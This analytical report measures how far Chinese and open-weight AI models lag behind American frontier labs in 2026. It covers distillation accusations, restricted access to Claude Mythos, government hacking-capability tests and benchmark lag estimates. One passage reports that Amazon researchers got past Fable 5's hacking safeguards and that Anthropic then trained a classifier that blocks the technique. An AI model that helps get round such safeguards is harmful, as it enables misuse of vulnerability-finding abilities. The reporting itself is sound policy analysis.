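Olmo 3, a fully open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other techniques, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI also distils its larger models into smaller "mini" versions. Judging by their speed, these may have several times fewer parameters than the originals, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of head-to-head votes. GPT-5-mini does noticeably worse on some benchmarks,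 so the votes overstate its ability, as votes between chatbots also did for the imitation models of 2023.

None of this adds up to a measurement. Olmo 3 saved training tokens and the mini models saved parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Epoch AI also gave several reasons why a rival might gain less than these examples suggest:

- Abilities fade as the student gets smaller. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range.
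- Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, especially where they have to recall facts.
- The leaders can keep their best models to themselves or restrict them to selected customers.
- To reason well across many kinds of task, a model still needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

Even a threefold saving in compute from distillation could roughly halve a follower's lag. Suppose the leaders' training compute quadruples every year and capability depends only on that compute. A follower with a tenth as much is then ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years behind, or about 20 months. If distillation triples its effective compute, the lag falls to ln (10/3) / ln 4 ≈ 0.9 years, or about 10 months. These assumptions are too simple for a forecast.

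A proper test would train the same model twice, once with a rival's outputs and once without. No developer has published such a test at the frontier, and Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect doubts that any will. In a July 2026 podcast with the researcher Nathan Lambert, *Open models recap*, he pointed out that a company publishing the comparison would have to reveal how it obtained the rival's data.

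### The accusations of 2026

Claims that Chinese developers were distilling American models had circulated since R1's release, and in 2026 the accusers began to give figures. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of breaching its terms of service by using its model Claude to improve their own.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What the laboratory sought, according to Anthropic |
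|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with high confidence from technical records, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It also said that when a new Claude model came out while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. If that is right, a follower with a working system can start learning from a new frontier model within a day of its release.

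The amounts differ enormously. If an average exchange contains 10,000 tokens, a figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert, MiniMax collected more than 100 billion tokens, or over 25 times the data behind the R1 students. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it had generated itself for those students. That could help with particular skills, but it is hard to see it as the foundation of DeepSeek's models. (Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and only with its own model.)

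Anthropic also said that these laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It published no measurement of how much any of their models had improved. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with the laboratories and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. Without this explanation, the laboratories' progress might suggest that the restrictions were failing.

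The American government repeated the accusation in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also argued that distilled models might lose their advantage as American companies got better at detecting and blocking distillation. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

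The agencies list the models they believe each company used. Moonshot, for example, allegedly took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and from GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2. The agencies also say that distillation made development significantly faster and cheaper, but not by how much. Billions of tokens would be a small share of the trillions used in pretraining, though a token of well-chosen post-training data can improve a model much more than a token of ordinary web text.

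The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Those eight could have contributed to the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later that year, but they could not have helped it match o1-preview in 130 days. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time. DeepSeek had told *Nature*'s referees that it did not train R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, and the agencies published no evidence that would let an outsider choose between the two accounts.

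There is little independent evidence of which labs trained on a rival's outputs. Some analysts look for signs of it by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI notes that these comparisons could mean DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but it is unsure how much weight to give them. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

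### The Chinese replies

None of the six companies responded when asked for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Earlier, on 27 July, eleven days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, China's commerce ministry had answered American threats of sanctions. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), it said that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and argued that the United States had ignored the "extremely short interval" between American frontier models and Chinese ones.

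A lag of three or four months is long enough for distillation to have helped a rival, but the lag alone does not show whether it did. The rival can have a base model ready when the new model is released and add the new model's answers during post-training, which took DeepSeek less than two weeks for R1. If Anthropic's account of MiniMax is accurate, collecting those answers can begin within a day of the release. A very short lag would still leave little room for copying, because a developer cannot train on a model's answers before it has access to the model, and collecting the data and training on it take time.

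The ministry replied to the September advisory a day after its release, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis" and called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It accused the United States of double standards, saying American companies had distilled Chinese models extensively. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

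At least one American company has trained on a Chinese model's outputs. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, a start-up in San Francisco, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its first model, Inkling. The legal position is different because Moonshot had released K2.5's weights for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. But this doesn't change what a lag shows, since Thinking Machines saved some work by starting from a rival's results, just as a Chinese company would by starting from Claude's.

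American industry was divided too. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter in July that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). The signatories asked policymakers not to confuse a standard method of building and testing models with unauthorised data collection. All of these companies have commercial reasons to want open models to spread.

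### The main cause or one of several

In the Reuters report of November 2026, informed people still disagreed about how much distillation had helped Chinese developers catch up. An American official familiar with talks between the two governments in July said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and AsiaOne gives no figures from either side.

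Much of the disagreement concerns reinforcement learning. In their podcast, Lambert and Brand argue that distillation matters less than it used to. A laboratory can use a stronger model's answers as examples for fine-tuning, early in post-training. A few years ago, a laboratory could get close to the frontier just by collecting more of these examples. Now the largest gains come later, from reinforcement learning. That requires difficult problems, reliable ways of checking the answers and a lot of compute, none of which a rival's answers provide directly.

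Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, drew the opposite conclusion. By Lambert's account, he argued that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a follower can use the leader's model to grade its own model's attempts. Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek gives this some support, since it includes requests for Claude to grade answers. But Lambert points out that a large training run involves millions of attempts, perhaps 20 to 40 million in Thinking Machines' case. Paying a frontier model to grade them all would be extremely expensive and probably too slow. All of DeepSeek's alleged exchanges would cover less than 1% of a run that size. They might be enough for DeepSeek to train or test its own cheaper grader, so the idea is not far-fetched, but DeepSeek would still have to do most of the grading on its own machines.

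Lambert also doubts that a better teacher model reliably produces a better student model. The best public dataset of reasoning examples in mid-2026 came from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had released more than a year earlier. Many researchers, including Lambert, had tried to improve on it with examples from newer and much stronger models, without clear success. This may be because the base models they used had already learned from text too similar to QwQ's. If Lambert is right, a company that obtained Claude's reasoning would still need its own know-how to benefit from it. He adds that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM models are good enough to learn from, so if distillation were sufficient, every other developer could have caught up with them.

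Kimi K3 also outperformed its alleged teacher, Claude Fable 5, on a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena, where K3 ranked first. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenged the belief that Chinese open models improve just by learning from American ones. The result makes distillation unlikely to explain all of K3's performance. It does not rule distillation out, because a student model can overtake its teacher with further training by reinforcement learning.

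Lambert estimates that a follower can gain a few months in a specific field by using a leader's outputs to start its own data collection. Others have reached similar conclusions by considering what would happen if followers lost access to those outputs. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, an essay from June 2026, accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new reasoning model an excellent start, but argues that Chinese laboratories would not be badly hampered without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for some laboratories, mostly the independent ones, because large technology companies have plenty of data of their own.

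These are informed opinions, and Lambert has argued publicly against restricting distillation, but they fit the experimental evidence better than the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation could not make up for a weak base model, and DeepSeek's student models did well only where their base models had enough knowledge and capacity. A laboratory that matches a frontier model partly by training on a rival's outputs has probably not discovered all of that rival's methods, but it must have mastered most of the development process itself.

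## Claude Mythos, Kimi K3 and the closed frontier of 2026

Rivals could use GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 fairly soon after their announcements, at least as paying customers. In April 2026, however, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model yet, and let only a few dozen organisations use it. Most competitors could neither try the model nor train on its outputs, so the case helps to show how much followers depend on access to the leader's product.

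OpenAI had a nearly equal model within weeks. Chinese laboratories came close in general ability by July, but they needed about half a year to catch up in hacking, the ability that had led Anthropic to hold back its own model.

### Who could use Mythos and Fable

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company attributed this to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. If that is right, a rival needed only a model that programmed and reasoned about as well, not a special technique for hacking.

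Anthropic did not offer the model to the public because it feared that attackers would misuse it. Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic's direct competitor Google, received access to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. By June the number had grown to about 150 in more than 15 countries, according to *U.S. Has 12 Months To Lock Down AI*.

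On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate programs called classifiers checked its conversations for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for signs that a customer was collecting answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a conversation, which happened in under 5% of sessions, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos 5 had no such block on hacking requests, and at first only organisations that already had Mythos Preview could use it. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

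Three days later, the US government used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

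The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

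A rival's delay could therefore be measured from any date between 24 February, when Anthropic's employees got Mythos Preview, and 1 July, when uninterrupted public access to a model of this class began. Those dates are 127 days apart, almost as long as DeepSeek took to match o1-preview.

### OpenAI and Google

Anthropic had a long lead, according to early estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point* cites reports that OpenAI was about six months from a model of comparable power. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic expected other groups to release models with similar hacking abilities in about 18 months.

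OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the end of April. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* credits Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* that GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos Preview in a British government test of whether a model could carry out a complete simulated attack.

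Three weeks was too short for OpenAI to imitate Mythos, since no laboratory can plan, train and test a new flagship model in under a month. OpenAI was not among Anthropic's partners, so it must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before it heard about Mythos. GPT-5.5 is therefore a clearer case of independent development than R1, because DeepSeek had more than four months to learn from OpenAI's announcement of o1. If Anthropic used private methods, OpenAI either had them too or did not need them.

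OpenAI also gave only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners unrestricted use of its models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Google took longer, at least in general ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place. Google had not been this close to the frontier since February.

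If Fable 5.1 was at least as capable as Fable 5, Google needed at most four and a half months to reach Fable 5's level. Google designs its own chips and had been one of Anthropic's partners since April, so neither a lack of hardware nor a lack of access to Mythos obviously explains the delay. Large laboratories with similar resources can evidently still be months apart.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and 37 days after Fable 5's release. K3 rivalled Fable 5 on several general benchmarks and beat it on Arena's coding leaderboard. The public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 of those 37 days. If Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's outputs, as the US government alleges, it probably did so after most of K3's development was done.

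In hacking, however, K3 was far behind. On 23 July, AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its counterpart within the American standards agency NIST, published a joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

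The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats K3's weakness in hacking as support for the distillation charge. This is plausible because Fable 5 passes hacking requests to an older model, so a model trained on Fable 5's answers would learn its programming but little of its hacking. But training a model less on security tasks would produce the same pattern of scores. K3's results also fit poorly with Anthropic's view that hacking ability follows from general skill. K3 was close to Fable 5 in programming but scored less than half as much as the American models in hacking, so more specific training probably matters too.

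Z.ai's GLM-5.3 roughly tied K3 on Artificial Analysis's general index. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made it solely by fine-tuning the previous model, GLM-5.2. It was so much better at finding and exploiting software flaws that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights to test its safety. A Chinese follower was now holding back a finished model, as the American leaders were. Its public release dates had therefore begun to overstate its real delay, while the American dates understated the leaders' advantage.

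GLM-5.2, which appeared in June, has the most detailed comparisons of any open-weight model. AISI gave it 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and allowed five attempts at each. It also ran the model ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI evaluated the model separately, and NIST reported the results.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Released | Lag |
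|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 months |

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It gives less weight to the long exercise because it has far fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks its methods slightly underestimate open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

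CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was further behind overall than in hacking, while testers found the reverse for K3. Chinese models therefore do not always lag most in hacking. The lag in each area depends heavily on what the developer trained for and which tests the evaluators chose.

The lags in the table are all backward-looking. GLM-5.2 matched the level closed models had reached in February, before the big jumps of April. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether or when open models would repeat those jumps.

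### Amodei's forecast

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said at an event in New York on 5 May that he "would guess" other AI laboratories were one to three months behind his own, and he put Chinese models "maybe six to 12 months behind". He was talking about hacking, and he treated these estimates as the time left to repair the flaws that Mythos had found.

His guess about how long other laboratories would need was already too long for OpenAI, which had released GPT-5.5. His guess about China took longer to test. If he meant the time remaining, he expected a Chinese model to reach Mythos's level between 5 November 2026 and 5 May 2027.

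When K3 came out ten weeks later, the forecast looked much too cautious on general benchmarks. The British and American tests a week after that showed that the forecast was still unresolved. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. Six to seven months before mid-October is between mid-March and mid-April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That range is too wide to show whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos or fell just short.

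Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later, on 23 October, and published the weights on 4 November. On 8 December AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest exercise.

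The length of the delay again depends on the dates, as the table shows.

| Start of the count | To K3.1 Pro's announcement | To its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff get Mythos Preview (24 February) | 241 days | 253 days |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (7 April) | 199 days | 211 days |
| Amodei makes his forecast (5 May) | 171 days | 183 days |
| Anthropic releases Mythos 5 (9 June) | 136 days | 148 days |

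Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the day before Amodei's forecast period began. If he was counting from when Anthropic reached that level, the result falls within his range, because Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On either reading, the short end of his forecast was about right, but the long end, a full year, would have misled anyone who planned by it.

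This verdict rests on one model and three exercises, and AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, not Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 at least about as strong as Mythos Preview, so a model that matches Mythos 5 has presumably matched Mythos Preview too. AISI also notes that Mythos 5 represents the June frontier. By October Anthropic was offering approved security professionals newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so Moonshot had reached the June level without catching up with the leader. The 136 days from Mythos 5 to K3.1 Pro fall within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI found in July.

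### When a low score is a choice

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. K3 had scored 33% on the same test.

The rise from 33% to 90.5% took no more than about three months. K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3, but *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot applied substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task at once. K3's base model was therefore already good enough for hacking. In July Moonshot lacked the later training, the stage that DeepSeek had also completed quickly for R1.

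Anthropic's models are a more extreme example. When Anthropic ran hacking tests on Fable 5 with classifiers blocking forbidden requests, the model made no progress. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, outperformed every other available model at hacking. Anyone who tested only Fable 5, the public version, would have concluded that Anthropic was years behind Moonshot.

A developer's best public score is therefore only a lower limit on what the developer can do. This matters more for hacking than for mathematics or programming, where companies have a strong incentive to release their strongest models. Lags in hacking are also harder to interpret, because caution or restricted access can make either the leader or the follower look less capable than it is.

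K3.1 Pro's general scores do not have this problem. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model overtook GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, although Raschka still counted it as 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December. Epoch AI had ranked GPT-6 Astra joint first that October. Moonshot had therefore overtaken one of the leading American models, but this does not establish that it had caught up with the United States.

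### The same results from unreleased models

Most comparisons of the leading laboratories use their released models. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began publishing results from stronger internal models, and twice they reported the same kind of discovery at almost the same time.

The first was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that each variable added to the logic problem 3-SAT must multiply the time needed to solve it by at least some fixed factor. Both companies' models found algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than that. OpenAI released its result on 26 October, with a proof that the program Lean had checked. Anthropic posted its own that month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, without human input.

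Anthropic's model therefore had the main idea ten days before OpenAI announced its result on 26 October, so it cannot have taken the idea from the announcement. OpenAI's model must have found the result before that date, so the interval between the two discoveries could be shorter or longer than ten days, and either company could have been first.

In the second case, the companies announced in a joint statement in early December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders do not know whether they found the same weaknesses. They also agreed to announce together, so the shared date does not show that they made their discoveries at the same time. This makes the case weaker evidence of simultaneous discovery than the refutation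 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Still, both cases suggest that the two companies' best internal models were close in ability at the end of 2026. If either company had a private method that put it a year ahead in mathematical research, it would probably have solved such famous problems long before the other. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were already evidence in April that the companies were close.

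The timing does not show that the companies use the same methods. Any sufficiently capable model can solve a given problem, whatever methods its developer used. Two laboratories with different secrets of about equal value would reach the same results at about the same time. So would two laboratories that had no secrets and relied on the same published research and similar numbers of chips. The companies could also have learned from each other through employees who changed jobs, or through rumours that a problem was within reach.

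Coincidence explains some of it too. Suppose two laboratories each solve a problem on a random day of the same year, independently of each other. The chance that the two dates are at most 14 days apart is:

1 − (1 − 14/365)² ≈ 7.5%

If both companies solved 20 such problems in a year, chance alone would likely produce one or two near-ties. They were also likely to try the same problems, because mathematicians and computer scientists agree fairly well on which open questions matter most. A proper test would count the important results that only one laboratory obtained and measure how long the other took to reproduce them without seeing the proof.

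Comparing the two 3-SAT algorithms could show whether the models found the same mathematical idea, but it would not settle the question either, because two models can find the same idea after quite different training. The speed with which others followed would not help much. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They had the published proof in front of them, so their speed shows how easy the result was to improve once it had been found, not how long they would have needed to build a model that could find it.

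## The lag measured across all models

The delays in individual cases depended heavily on the choice of model, test and dates. Averaging over many models should even out these differences, and several groups tried it in 2025 and 2026. Their estimates of how far the best open-weight models trailed in the first half of 2026 still ranged from about two months to about ten, mainly because they used different tests and counted the months differently.

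### Putting different tests on one scale

Developers rarely run their models on the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks stop being informative, so nobody can directly compare a score from 2023 with one from 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. As scaling01 explains, the method gives each model one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets two: its difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is:

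score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers jointly, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one a difficulty of 145, both with a slope of 0.1. One model takes only the easy test and scores 88%. Another takes only the hard test and scores 38%. The formula gives both models a capability of about 140, although they have no test in common. This works because other models took both tests, and their results determine how much harder the hard test is.

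Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Because each model gets a single score, one that programs very well but knows little science can score the same as one with the opposite strengths.

### Months and points

With every model on one scale, a follower's distance from the leader can be measured as the vertical gap, which is the difference in points on a given day, or the horizontal gap, which is the backward-looking lag in months.

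In Epoch AI's data on 28 May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a vertical gap of about 8 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, had passed Kimi's level on 18 November 2025, so the horizontal gap was just over six months.

Dividing the gap in points by the rate of progress gives the lag in time. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so an 8-point gap equals a lag of about seven months. Epoch AI also finds that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024. At the earlier pace, the same gap would have equaled a lag of about 13 months. Faster progress can therefore nearly halve the lag in months even when followers remain just as far behind in ability.

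A gap in scores can also sound smaller than it is. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Converting that 2.7% into months requires knowing how fast the leaders' scores on the same measure are rising. If they rise 5% a year, the gap is about half a year's progress.

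### Epoch AI's averages

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores at a given time was 7 points. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the averages since January 2026 were four months and 8 points.

The rise from three months to four is too small to show that the followers were falling further behind. It is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate, and Epoch AI had also changed its method. For the first estimate, it measured the time between the two groups reaching each capability level that both had reached. For the second, it found the best open-weight model available on each day and the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that model.

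Missing scores also made the followers look further behind in October than they were. The best open-weight model with a score at the time was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, about ten points behind GPT-5. Epoch AI warned that the gap would probably shrink once it had enough results for newer models. By the following May, Epoch AI had rated a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 at 145.8, four points behind GPT-5.

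Chinese models have trailed American ones by longer, an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The lag was longest at the start, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024.

The longer Chinese lag seems odd beside an open-weight lag of four months, since nearly all the best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. Part of the difference arises because the strongest open-weight models before mid-2024 were mostly American, so the open-weight average leaves out much of China's slow start. The two comparisons also define ties differently. Epoch AI's comparison between countries treated two models as equal only if their scores were within one point, whereas the four-month figure counts a much weaker model as equal if the data cannot rule out a tie. Without that allowance, the open-weight lag is six months, close to the Chinese average.

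The comparison between countries also covers only the best models from each. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, was about three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Evidently, being American was not enough to keep a company close to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Counting thresholds on 17 benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, measures the lag on 17 benchmarks separately rather than combining them into one scale. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time from when the first closed model crosses each threshold to when the first open-weight model does. This produced about 110 lags.

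Not every evaluator tests every model, so the first model on record to cross a threshold may not have been the first that could. The team had Claude Opus 4.7 judge each case and reject those where a missing model would probably have changed the result. The team then reviewed the cases and restored some they thought Claude had rejected too cautiously.

On the nine public benchmarks, open-weight models were four to six months behind. On the eight with private questions, they were eight to ten months behind. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and have grown since. The two sets of benchmarks do not overlap, so the shared trend is probably not a quirk of a few tests.

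The threshold method tends to give longer lags than a comparison on the day a model comes out. Suppose closed models pass 40% on some test in January, 45% in April and 50% in July, and in October the best open-weight score jumps from below 40% to 50%. The new open-weight model is three months behind on release day, but the method also counts the 40% and 45% thresholds, so it records lags of nine, six and three months, an average of six. A reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could count as ten months behind on one test when newer closed models had scored about the same. The team replied that the model was less than ten months behind, but it had closed a gap that had been open for about that long.

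### American government tests

CAISI, the American government's testing body, found in November 2025 that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American models. CAISI quantified the lag in 2026.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April. DeepSeek's own results placed it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

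CAISI also uses item response theory, but it estimates the difficulty of each individual question. It gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

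| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Seen by few outsiders | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
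| Overall rating | | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek's model roughly matches Opus 4.6 on the three public tests and falls far behind on the other two. Some of this pattern must come from the tests themselves, rather than from DeepSeek training for the public ones, because OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini has nearly the same profile, with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and only 41% on PortBench. PortBench still separates middling models from excellent ones, but science and mathematics scores are too close to the maximum to separate them well.

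The result was similar for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI placed six months behind overall. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which would put it no more than two months behind. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, but it scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

CAISI is part of the American government, which has a stake in the answer, but it took sensible precautions. It chose its tests before it saw the results, ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the recommended settings, and checked that it could reproduce the developers' scores on GPQA Diamond.

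Others measured the same models with Artificial Analysis's general index and got much shorter lags. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026) calculated the lags for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and scaling01 calculated the lag for Kimi K3. The table gives the results in months.

| Model | Developer's own tests | Artificial Analysis index | ECI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
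| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 2.2 | – | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.6–2 (coding only) | 3.4 | – | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 1.2–1.6 | 4.4–5.3 (preliminary) | – |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming tasks, on which Chinese laboratories do well. scaling01 considers it more a measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability. From K3's score on that index, scaling01 predicted an ECI of 158.3, but the first real results gave 155.5. The 2.8-point difference is within the prediction's error range, but at 14 points a year it corresponds to more than two months.

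### How Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 52 days behind to 93

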